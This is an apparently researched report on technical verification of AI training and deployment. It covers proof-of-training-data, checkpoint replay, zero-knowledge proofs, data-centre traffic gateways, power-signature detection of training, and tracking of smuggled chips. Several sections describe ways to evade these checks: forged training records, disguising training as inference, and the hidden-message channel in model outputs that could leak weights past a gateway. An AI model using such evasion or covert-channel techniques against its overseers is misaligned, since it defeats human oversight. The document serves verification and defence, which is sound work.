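If the record holds up, the verifier can work out the computation for itself. Training a standard model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of data. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 23 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

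6 × 10^12 × 2.3 × 10^13 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

which is over the 10^26 threshold, whatever the developer's letter to the regulator says.

The snapshots tie the record to real hardware. The sampling formula applies to chips as well as records, so the logs of 300 randomly chosen chips would probably expose an undeclared run that used 1% of all the chips, if the logs cover the right period and nobody has tampered with them. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this kind of logging was one to five years away, but said that an attempt with existing chips would probably be useful. Ansari describes a more ambitious design, in which a separate processor sealed in with each AI chip would count the chip's operations and record hashes of the training data. That design needs more research before it could withstand a determined state.

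The verifier also needs the data, the code and the weights. To protect them, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes re-running the saved steps in a data centre that both sides trust, similar to the neutral site Harack suggests for tests.

### How much re-running is enough?

Suppose the developer cuts the 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP run into 10,000 equal stretches. The sampling formula then gives the number of stretches the verifier must re-run for a 95% chance of hitting at least one false one. (The formula overstates the work when the sample is a large part of the pool, so the last two rows use the exact calculation.)

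| False stretches | Stretches to re-run | Share of the original computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 100 | About 300 | 3% |
| 10 | About 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

Three per cent of this model's training compute is 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator with 1,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would need about four months to check this one model. The developer also has to store the checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint takes 2 terabytes and 10,000 of them take 20 petabytes, not counting the extra data that the training software needs to resume from a checkpoint.

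The bottom row is the most worrying for rules about data. A single stretch of this run covers 2.3 billion tokens, or roughly 23,000 books, which is enough to hold a collection of prohibited biological sequences. Re-running stretches at random would very likely miss it. The verifier needs a way to check every stretch using less computation, and to decide which ones to re-run.

### Proof-of-training-data

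*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines "proof-of-training-data" as any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a model. The procedure should nearly always accept a true record and nearly always reject a false one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed a procedure but could not prove mathematically that it meets this standard, and they offered it as a set of tools for others to attack and improve.

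A developer could invent a false training record that is consistent from start to finish and ends in the same model. For example, the declared run might begin from weights that an undeclared run had already trained. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to hash every item in its dataset, combine the hashes with a short number it chooses, and hash the result. The final string determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Any change to the data changes both, so the developer cannot easily tailor either to a false record.

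The other danger is a record whose checkpoints did not come from the declared data. Here the test relies on a habit of language models, which for a while do unusually well on text they have just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this for a piece of text d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, and held-out text is material the developer kept out of training. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, and then slowly fade. The verifier can look for the jump in every stretch using only 1% of the data.

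It can also estimate how much declared data the developer skipped. Suppose the verifier sets a threshold for the size of the jump so that 10% of the held-out texts fall below it. If the model trained on all of a stretch, perhaps only 1% of the texts in it will fall below the threshold. If the developer secretly skipped half of them, the figure will be about 5.5%, halfway between 1% and 10%. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the share skipped. An upper estimate doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, but it gives the verifier a good reason to re-run that stretch.

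In the main experiments, the team trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three models from the Pythia family, the largest with 1 billion parameters, whose makers had published the exact order of the training data. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but seemed weaker near the end of training. The team then tried several kinds of false record.

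| False record | Evidence against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of two runs presented as one | Abrupt change in the weights; no trace of earlier declared data | Caught |
| Invented checkpoints | No jump on the data the model had supposedly just seen | Caught |
| Declared data left out | Too many texts without a jump | Flagged, even when only 5% was missing |
| Undeclared data added in bulk | Unusually large change in the weights; re-run gives a different result | Caught |
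| A modest amount of undeclared data in a few stretches | None that is reliable | Missed |
| Very small changes to the weights | None that is reliable | Missed |

Checking the start, the data order and the jumps takes about 1.3% of the original training computation. Re-running 300 of the 10,000 stretches in the example would bring the total to 4.3%.

These tests make it much harder to understate a run's size. If a developer cut 6 × 10^25 FLOP out of the middle of its record, only one of the 10,000 stretches might be false, and random sampling would have a 3% chance of picking it. But the weights would change far more in that stretch than in its neighbours, so the verifier would know where to look. Prohibited data is still hard to detect, because the memorisation test can only check text the verifier knows about. Choi and colleagues also concede that their methods cannot yet detect copyright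 violations or a deliberately planted flaw.

A larger gap has opened since 2023 because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of what their best models can do. The procedure needs the whole dataset, or at least a large batch of it, before training on it begins. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data as it goes, so the developer cannot fix the data and its order in advance. Baker and colleagues add that the verifier has to read the training code as well as run it, because code written to deceive will give the same misleading result when it is re-run.

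### Why the numbers don't match exactly

Even an honest re-run may end with slightly different weights. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up. An AI chip splits long sums into pieces and adds them in parallel. The split depends on the type of chip, the software version and the amount of work the chip is handling at once. The small differences build up over thousands of training steps.

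Choi and colleagues deal with this by setting a tolerance. They take the distance between the re-run weights and the recorded ones, and divide it by the average distance the two runs moved from the starting checkpoint:

error = gap between the two results ÷ average distance moved

If both runs moved about 50 units and finished 1 unit apart, the error is 2%. The verifier repeats some honest training to learn how large the error normally gets and sets the limit a little higher. The verifier will accuse honest developers if the limit is too strict and could miss undeclared work if it is too loose.

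*OVIG* (2026) applies the same idea to outsourced training. A customer publishes the task, the data and the tolerance, and a provider trains the model and commits to its checkpoints. A committee then replays randomly chosen intervals, and the provider gets paid only if all of them pass. The customer has an easier job than a regulator because it chose the data itself and doesn't have to find out what the provider used.

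Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that verifiers can often require an exact match instead of allowing for small numerical differences. His tests covered inference, which uses the same kind of arithmetic as training. When he fixed the chip type, the software, the number format and the way the model was split across chips, the results matched to the last bit, even between cards in different companies' data centres. Some results changed with the number of requests in a batch, so a developer would have to record that number each time. The only random differences came from software for certain compressed models, because it lets the chip add partial sums in whatever order they arrive.

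Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several types of NVIDIA chip on an ordinary processor. It reproduced a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model bit for bit. This could help rival states check one another, because the verifier would not need to own the prover's chips. The rounding errors would also serve as evidence, since the last digits would not match if a developer had misreported its hardware or software.

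Exact agreement is harder to arrange in training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang found that forcing chips to add numbers in a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight chips in one common arrangement. In another arrangement, which splits each layer between chips, the available settings cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. Developers of large models would need new software to avoid that loss, and the team has proposed a design for it.

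### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

Re-running saved steps exposes the developer's secrets to whoever does it. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For inference, the developer proves roughly that it knows a set of weights matching a given commitment, and that the declared model with those weights turns a given prompt into a given answer. The verifier sees the prompt, the answer and usually the model's general design, but not the weights or any intermediate results.

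It seems odd that anyone could check a long calculation without repeating it, but a simpler example shows how. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a list of random numbers, r, and checks whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

This check takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, a table C with even one wrong entry passes with a probability of at most 1/p, which is about one in 2 billion for a prime near 2 billion. Full proof systems use related checks in which the verifier never sees the tables. They also link the checks from one layer of the model to the next and add random values to hide what the prover needs to keep secret.

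Most of these systems do arithmetic with remainders, which does not allow rounding, so they need a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version is a slightly different model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, found that the whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two other models, converting to whole numbers lowered accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics by less than two percentage points. A proof about the whole-number version does not cover the answers customers receive unless the company serves them that version.

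These proofs have quickly become faster. zkLLM, a system from 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that proving one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model takes 388 seconds. Solberg's Sable, released in November 2026, proves a prompt and reply totalling 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. That is about 50 times as long as Sable's own software takes to run the model, and about 90 times as long as a standard fast set-up takes. The proof costs about 6.4 cents in rented computing time.

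Sable is not zero-knowledge, however, because each proof leaks a little information about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights, and it works on a much larger model. Solberg describes using it to prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival way of checking inference, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt, plus about 21 seconds to verify the proof. Processing that prompt normally takes about two operations per active parameter per token, or 3.3 × 10^13 operations. A chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second could do that in under a tenth of a second, so by this rough estimate,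 proving the token takes 700 times as long as computing it. Proving 24 prompts together lowers the ratio to about 110.

These proofs take too much computing to produce for every chatbot conversation, but the amount is acceptable for an audit. A regulator that wanted proofs of 1,000 answers might pay for a few days of computing. Other methods need less computing but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one in which the company commits to every intermediate value in a calculation and then reveals those along a sampled path through the model. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but it discloses some of the weights and can miss an error off the path.

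### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover training. A developer can prove that the declared procedure, starting from committed weights and using a committed dataset, produces the committed model, and can now keep the data secret as well. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the developer could then answer questions about its dataset with further proofs. For example, it might prove that no sequence on a prohibited list appears in the data, without revealing the data.

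Proving training takes much more computation, because each step includes running the model, calculating a change to every weight, and applying those changes. A large run has many thousands of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles performance figures for earlier systems. One of these, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove a single step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days, for a model about 100,000 times smaller than the hypothetical one with a trillion parameters.

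Fine-tuning is easier to prove, since a developer can keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on how many weights are added. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite another system, VeriLoRA, that needs about 250 seconds per step for a 13-billion-parameter model.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time |
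|---|---|---|---|
| Sable (not zero-knowledge) | A prompt and reply, 4,096 tokens in all | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 401 billion | 58.8 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A test result on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| Kaizen | One step of full training | 10 million | 882 seconds |

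zkLLMPoT proves a model's score on a test and, despite its name, nothing about how the model was trained. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This order stops the developer from adjusting the model to suit the questions. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. The proving times are sums of separate measurements of the model's main operations, so a complete proof could take longer. Because the developer sees the questions, an auditor with a confidential test about biological weapons would do better with an enclave.

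Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a whole training run would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training itself. On the same chips, the proof for a 290-day run would take roughly 400,000 years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid this by combining proofs with sampling. In their design, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the model's architecture before training. At every step, it also commits to selected intermediate results, while a device the auditor trusts records hashes of the traffic between machines. The auditor later chooses a few steps at random, and the developer proves only those. The proofs would cover the chips' actual arithmetic, including rounding, so the developer would not need a whole-number version of the model.

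The team estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, not counting the proofs. Nobody has built it yet. In June 2026 the team thought a deployable proof of concept was about three years away, and listed 13 problems that would have to be solved first. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include many of the largest current models. And because the auditor checks only a sample of the steps, the auditor would probably miss a violation confined to a handful of them, however strong the cryptography.

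### The run that nobody declared

Even a flawless result from either method cannot rule out a second training run that the developer did not declare. Shavit's 2023 proposal also has chips keep logs for this reason. A snapshot that matched none of the declared runs would reveal a hidden one, and compute accounting might too, but only if the run used chips that the inspectors know about.

A developer could use a large undeclared model to write the training data for a smaller declared one. It could then truthfully declare that data, commit to it and prove every training step that followed. The verifier would learn exactly what the declared model trained on, but not where the text came from or how much computation went into writing it.

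## Monitoring a data centre's traffic and power use

A developer can leave a training run out of its records, but the run still needs chips and electricity, and the finished model has to leave the data centre before anyone can run it elsewhere. A verifier who knows where the data centre is can try to measure its power use and the data going in and out.

Reading the power and activity figures that AI chips already report would be simplest, but Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that software under the operator's control collects them. The operator could invent the figures or replay old ones. More secure chips would help, but Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers can add monitoring equipment outside the chips in existing data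 centres, and design it for security instead of speed.

### A gateway between the data centre and the outside world

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre. Traffic from the internet usually arrives encrypted, and a server near the entrance decrypts it. The gateway would sit just behind that server, where it could read the decrypted traffic before it reaches individual machines. The design requires that no chip have any other link to the outside.

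A customer's prompt or a model's answer travels as a stream of packets, small parcels of data with a header that works like an address label. The gateway handles them in this order:

1. It overwrites the parts of each header that a sender can fill in freely, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. This removes most of the room for secret messages in headers and timing.
2. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes.
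3. The operator stores the full contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the operator sends the matching data to a secure cluster, which repeats the computation and checks that the result gives the same hash.

The verifier learns whether the hashes match but never reads the data. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

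The gateway cannot stop an operator from training an undeclared model inside the building, but it makes the model much harder to use, because either its weights or its answers would have to pass through the gateway. The operator would then have to explain the hashes of those weights or answers, which replaying the declared model would not reproduce.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's processors

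Two rival states would struggle to agree on a single processor that neither could have tampered with. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of techniques for checking how a chip was designed and made, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their design avoids this problem by letting each side bring its own processors and watch the other's.

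They do this with optical splitters, which have no electronics and divert part of the light in one fibre into another. The verifier relies on one processor to compute the hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of the outgoing data, so the operator can compute the same hashes from its own data and confirm that nothing else is leaving. A device that the operator controls then sets the timing of the hashes, to prevent the verifier's processor from using it to send signals. Another splitter beyond that device lets the verifier confirm that the operator has not altered the hashes.

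Whoever chose the random numbers that overwrite the headers could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Each side picks a string of random bits and sends the other a commitment to it, and then both reveal their strings. The gateway compares the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's string.

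Very short messages are easy to guess from their hashes. A chatbot often sends its answer one token at a time, so the verifier could work out the whole conversation by guessing each token from a vocabulary of only 200,000. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over about a hundred packets.

### Speed, cost and unsolved problems

Nobody had built the device when the paper came out. The paper reports only one measured speed, about 39 million bits per second in a software simulation. It estimates that a data centre with 100,000 chips could send out 40 gigabytes (320 billion bits) per second, about 8,000 times as much. Purpose-built hardware should close most of that gap. Other teams have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 billion bits per second, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that about an eighth of a $4,000 programmable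 chip could hash 410 billion bits per second. Nobody has yet tested whether the parts work together against an operator who is trying to cheat.

A demonstration device would probably cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts adding little. Storage would cost more. In the worst case, the operator of a 100,000-chip data centre would have to store 1,260 petabytes of data a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is still less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and packaging the data more efficiently could cut the storage cost by a factor of 100 or more.

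The largest unsolved problem is that the model's answers can carry hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a replay that allows for small rounding differences leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could therefore leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer, but it is a serious weakness in a device meant to stop undeclared models from leaving.

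Exact replays like those Cankaya tested would remove most of this room for hidden messages. Very short messages would still be almost impossible to stop, and an operator might need only a few bits to report that a secret experiment had worked. The gateway also doesn't cover radio signals or other hidden links, so inspectors would have to check the building itself.

Taps deeper inside the data centre could record what the chips send one another, but they would produce a very large amount of data. Baker and colleagues estimate around 100 gigabytes per second for a tap between servers and a terabyte per second for one between chips, so a one-terabyte drive would fill within about ten seconds. The taps would have to keep random samples instead, and nobody has yet worked out how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. The pattern of traffic might still reveal whether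 chips are training a model or running one, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts this for traffic within a server, since both activities spread their work across chips.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

The gateway's hashes are useful only if the verifier can check that the declared model produced the hashed answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to do this that allows for rounding differences.

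A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. If the verifier has the model, the prompt and the seed, it can work out which token should have come next. It can also run the whole answer through the model in one pass, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

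In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched the ones the verifier expected. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The method scores each token by how far it fell short of the expected one, then averages the scores. Given a 300-token sample from the original model and another from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, it would rank the compressed model as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time.

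When honest providers could use either of two types of chip, the verifier had to tolerate larger differences, so a slight increase in the randomness of one model's answers became hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed records of the model's internal activity and needs only two tokens. This version shows only that the text is consistent with the model, and the provider could have produced the text some other way.

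Cankaya's exact method leaves less room for cheating, but a verifier without the right chips would have to imitate them in software. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the real chip. Rival states could afford it for a few spot checks, but would probably need approximate matching for the other checks.

### Adding up the computation

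Replaying answers confirms work that the operator declared. To look for work it did not declare, the verifier can turn to compute accounting.

Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. If they run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The operator declares one model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took

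6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The remaining 1.3 × 10^25 operations equal 38 days of the whole cluster's work and are enough to train a second model above the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. But there are many innocent explanations, and the verifier can check most of them.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The chips answered customers' prompts | Hashes from the gateway, with a sample of answers replayed |
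| Some training runs failed, or were small experiments | Saved checkpoints and logs that the verifier can re-run |
| The chips were idle or under repair | A drop in power use |
| The chips ran more slowly than 40% of their maximum | Re-running part of the work on similar chips |
| The training software repeated some operations | The training code |
| The operator trained an undeclared model | Any computation that the other explanations leave over |

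Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. If the software repeated the whole forward pass, the run would need eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, or 2.4 × 10^25 in total, which would nearly halve the gap.

The assumption about speed matters even more. If the chips had run at 23% of their maximum instead of 40%, the declared model would account for everything. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A verifier cannot rely on the operator's own figure, because understating it could hide an entire training run.

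Electricity use offers an independent estimate:

operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

Both quantities on the right are uncertain. A meter on the whole building also counts cooling and networking, which the verifier has to subtract. The number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data the chip moves to and from memory, and its temperature. If the energy figure could be off by 10% either way, the estimated total ranges from 2.8 to 3.4 × 10^25 operations. Subtracting the declared run leaves a gap of 1.0 to 1.6 × 10^25, so a 10% error in the total becomes an error of about 24% in the gap. If the efficiency figure could also be off by 10% in the same direction, the gap could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.0 × 10^25.

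A 10% error matters more in a larger data centre. With 100,000 chips, it would amount to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the smaller data centre could perform in total. Meters on individual chips would reduce the error, but the verifier would need thousands and might have to alter the servers to fit them.

The verifier also has to decide how efficient to assume the declared run was. If it assumes the highest possible efficiency, the operator cannot hide other work by claiming poor performance. At an assumed 50% utilisation, the declared model would account for only 10 million of the 21.6 million chip-hours available, so an honest company with inefficient software would appear to be hiding work. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies improve their software, which is sensible for a domestic regulator but awkward between rival states.

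### What the power supply reveals

Moment-to-moment changes in power use can also show what the chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power as the chip updated the model's weights.

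They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing each with a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the lower rates to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

A detector trained on known disguises might miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained a detector only on declared work and had it flag everything else. On one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is low for one chip, but at the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an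 hour.

This method also depends on a recording that contains only the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the detector can learn to treat training as declared work and then miss it without any sign of a fault. Kimpson found that testing the detector on known training exposes some faulty recordings but not all.

A single power meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that takes at least two readings per second. In the simulation, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

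Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising training, and only an extreme version of one defeated the detector. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, an AI model trained with this disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computation to learn as much. These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a model of a data centre, and the researchers warn that other work with a similar rhythm could also set off the detector.

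In the example with 10,000 chips, these methods could help explain the missing 38 days. If the operator says the chips were answering customers' prompts, a strong training rhythm would contradict that claim. The methods would be less useful during the declared training run, when the verifier already expects that rhythm.

### Six layers of checks

Each of these methods has gaps, so Baker and colleagues recommend building six layers of verification, each of which could ideally detect a violation on its own.

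| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran, including remote attestation | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and flaws in chips are hard to fix |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The analysis is unsolved, and the best taps need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, combined with re-running declared work | Estimates are imprecise |
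| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The case for several layers is partly arithmetic. If each has only a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is

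1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 98%

The layers can also protect one another. An operator would probably need engineers to tamper with a network tap, and any of them might reveal the tampering.

Independence is hard to achieve, however. The layers for taps and sensors would probably both use secure clusters to analyse data and repeat computations, so an operator that compromised those clusters could weaken both layers. If one flaw disabled all three technical layers, the chance of detection in this example would fall to 87.5%. States would do better to buy equipment from different makers and have different teams test it than to install six layers that share a weak point.

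### How ready is the hardware?

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and the controls around it. Several of these methods apply to monitoring data centres. Ansari based the ratings on published research, not new tests.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections; rough power monitoring; recognising AI training when the operator cooperates |
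| Near-term (needs engineering but no basic research) | Power monitoring that identifies AI work; recognising training when the operator tries to hide it |
| Needs research and development | Counters for operations inside chips; proofs of training; FlexHEG |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with cryptographic approval from several parties |

The tools that are ready mostly suit a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, while those a treaty would need most are among the least mature. The evidence on power monitoring has improved since April, when Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. The two studies led by Kimpson have since measured this, though one used a single chip and the other used simulated data.

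The sealed processor for counting a chip's operations is part of a design called FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". The processor would sit beside the AI chip, monitor all the instructions and data going in and out, and sign evidence that the chip had followed a rule. If someone opened its case, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

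This would give the verifier a much closer view than a gateway or a power meter. But both sides would have to trust the guard processor, a problem the gateway avoids. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published a figure for how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari cites an estimate that counters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If guard processors took as long, a treaty signed today could not rely on them until the 2030s.

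### Leaks, control and untested equipment

A device that can verify what a chip is doing may also be able to spy on it. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover the design of an AI model and even its weights. An operator therefore has good reason to refuse a rival's sensor on its power cables. One compromise would be a sensor that takes readings less often. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, accuracy hardly fell when they kept only one reading in 256. Somebody would still need to establish how much a thief could learn from the less frequent readings.

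The gateway protects the operator's secrets better, because the verifier receives only hashes. Customers may like it less, because the operator has to keep a full record of their conversations for as long as the verifier might ask about them. Hackers or the operator's own government could try to obtain those records. Deleting them sooner would reduce that danger, but would also give the verifier less time to check them.

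Governments could also misuse monitoring equipment to control who may use AI. A power meter only takes readings, but some FlexHEG designs could switch off a chip whose licence had expired. Ansari warns that such powers would give the few countries that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, leverage over everyone else. Authoritarian governments could use them against their critics, and large AI companies might press for rules that kept out smaller rivals. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring only very large amounts of computation and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Those safeguards would help, but a country that depends on imported chips might reasonably prefer equipment that cannot switch them off.

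Nearly all of this equipment is unproven, which is the most immediate objection to it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, reports that some practical work has begun. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures, so its findings should be more informative than a demonstration in which everyone wants the equipment to work.

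## Locating exported AI chips

Network taps and power meters are useful only if the verifier knows where the chips are. The US government already has this problem. It restricts sales of the most advanced American chips to China, so it has to find out whether chips shipped to Malaysia or Singapore are still in those countries.

The United States already checks conduct on foreign soil under these export controls, which it imposes alone rather than by agreement with other states. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that the controls still apply to chips after export, so a Malaysian company that resells an American chip to a banned buyer is liable under US law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine the company, but putting its managers on trial usually requires extraditing them, and checking its records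 or warehouse may also depend on the Malaysian government. Much of the pressure on foreign buyers to comply probably comes from their wish to buy more chips.

### Licences, declarations and site visits

The older checks begin before the sale. An exporter of controlled chips applies to BIS for a licence, naming the buyer, the quantity and the destination. The buyer attests to how it will use the chips, and the exporter checks for the buyer's name on government lists of restricted customers. The exporter must also investigate warning signs, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business. After delivery, officials can visit the site and compare the serial numbers on the machines with those on record.

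These checks get weaker as the chips change hands. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, and the distributors supply small resellers worldwide. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does only if they know it plans to divert the chips. Grunewald told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that smuggling usually involves a distributor or shell company in a third country, which imports the chips legally, sends them on to China and then disappears.

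Site visits can fail too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that inspectors examined non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector could detect a replica by switching the machine on and having its chips produce a signed proof of identity. That takes longer than reading serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and using signed proofs for confirmation.

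BIS has a small budget and old technology for this work. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still be too little.

### How many chips go missing

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) put the number of smuggled chips in the tens of thousands a year. A Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, though smugglers probably charge more, which would mean fewer chips. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. All these figures are rough because nobody can count undetected shipments.

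Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By October 2026, Infobae reported, the company was saying that the diverted quantity was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. Nvidia may be right about the proportion, but even 33,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would complete a large training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 88 days.

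On 30 November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped servers that reportedly turned up in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The servers contained Nvidia's Blackwell chips. US authorities are also criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

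### Timing a chip's reply

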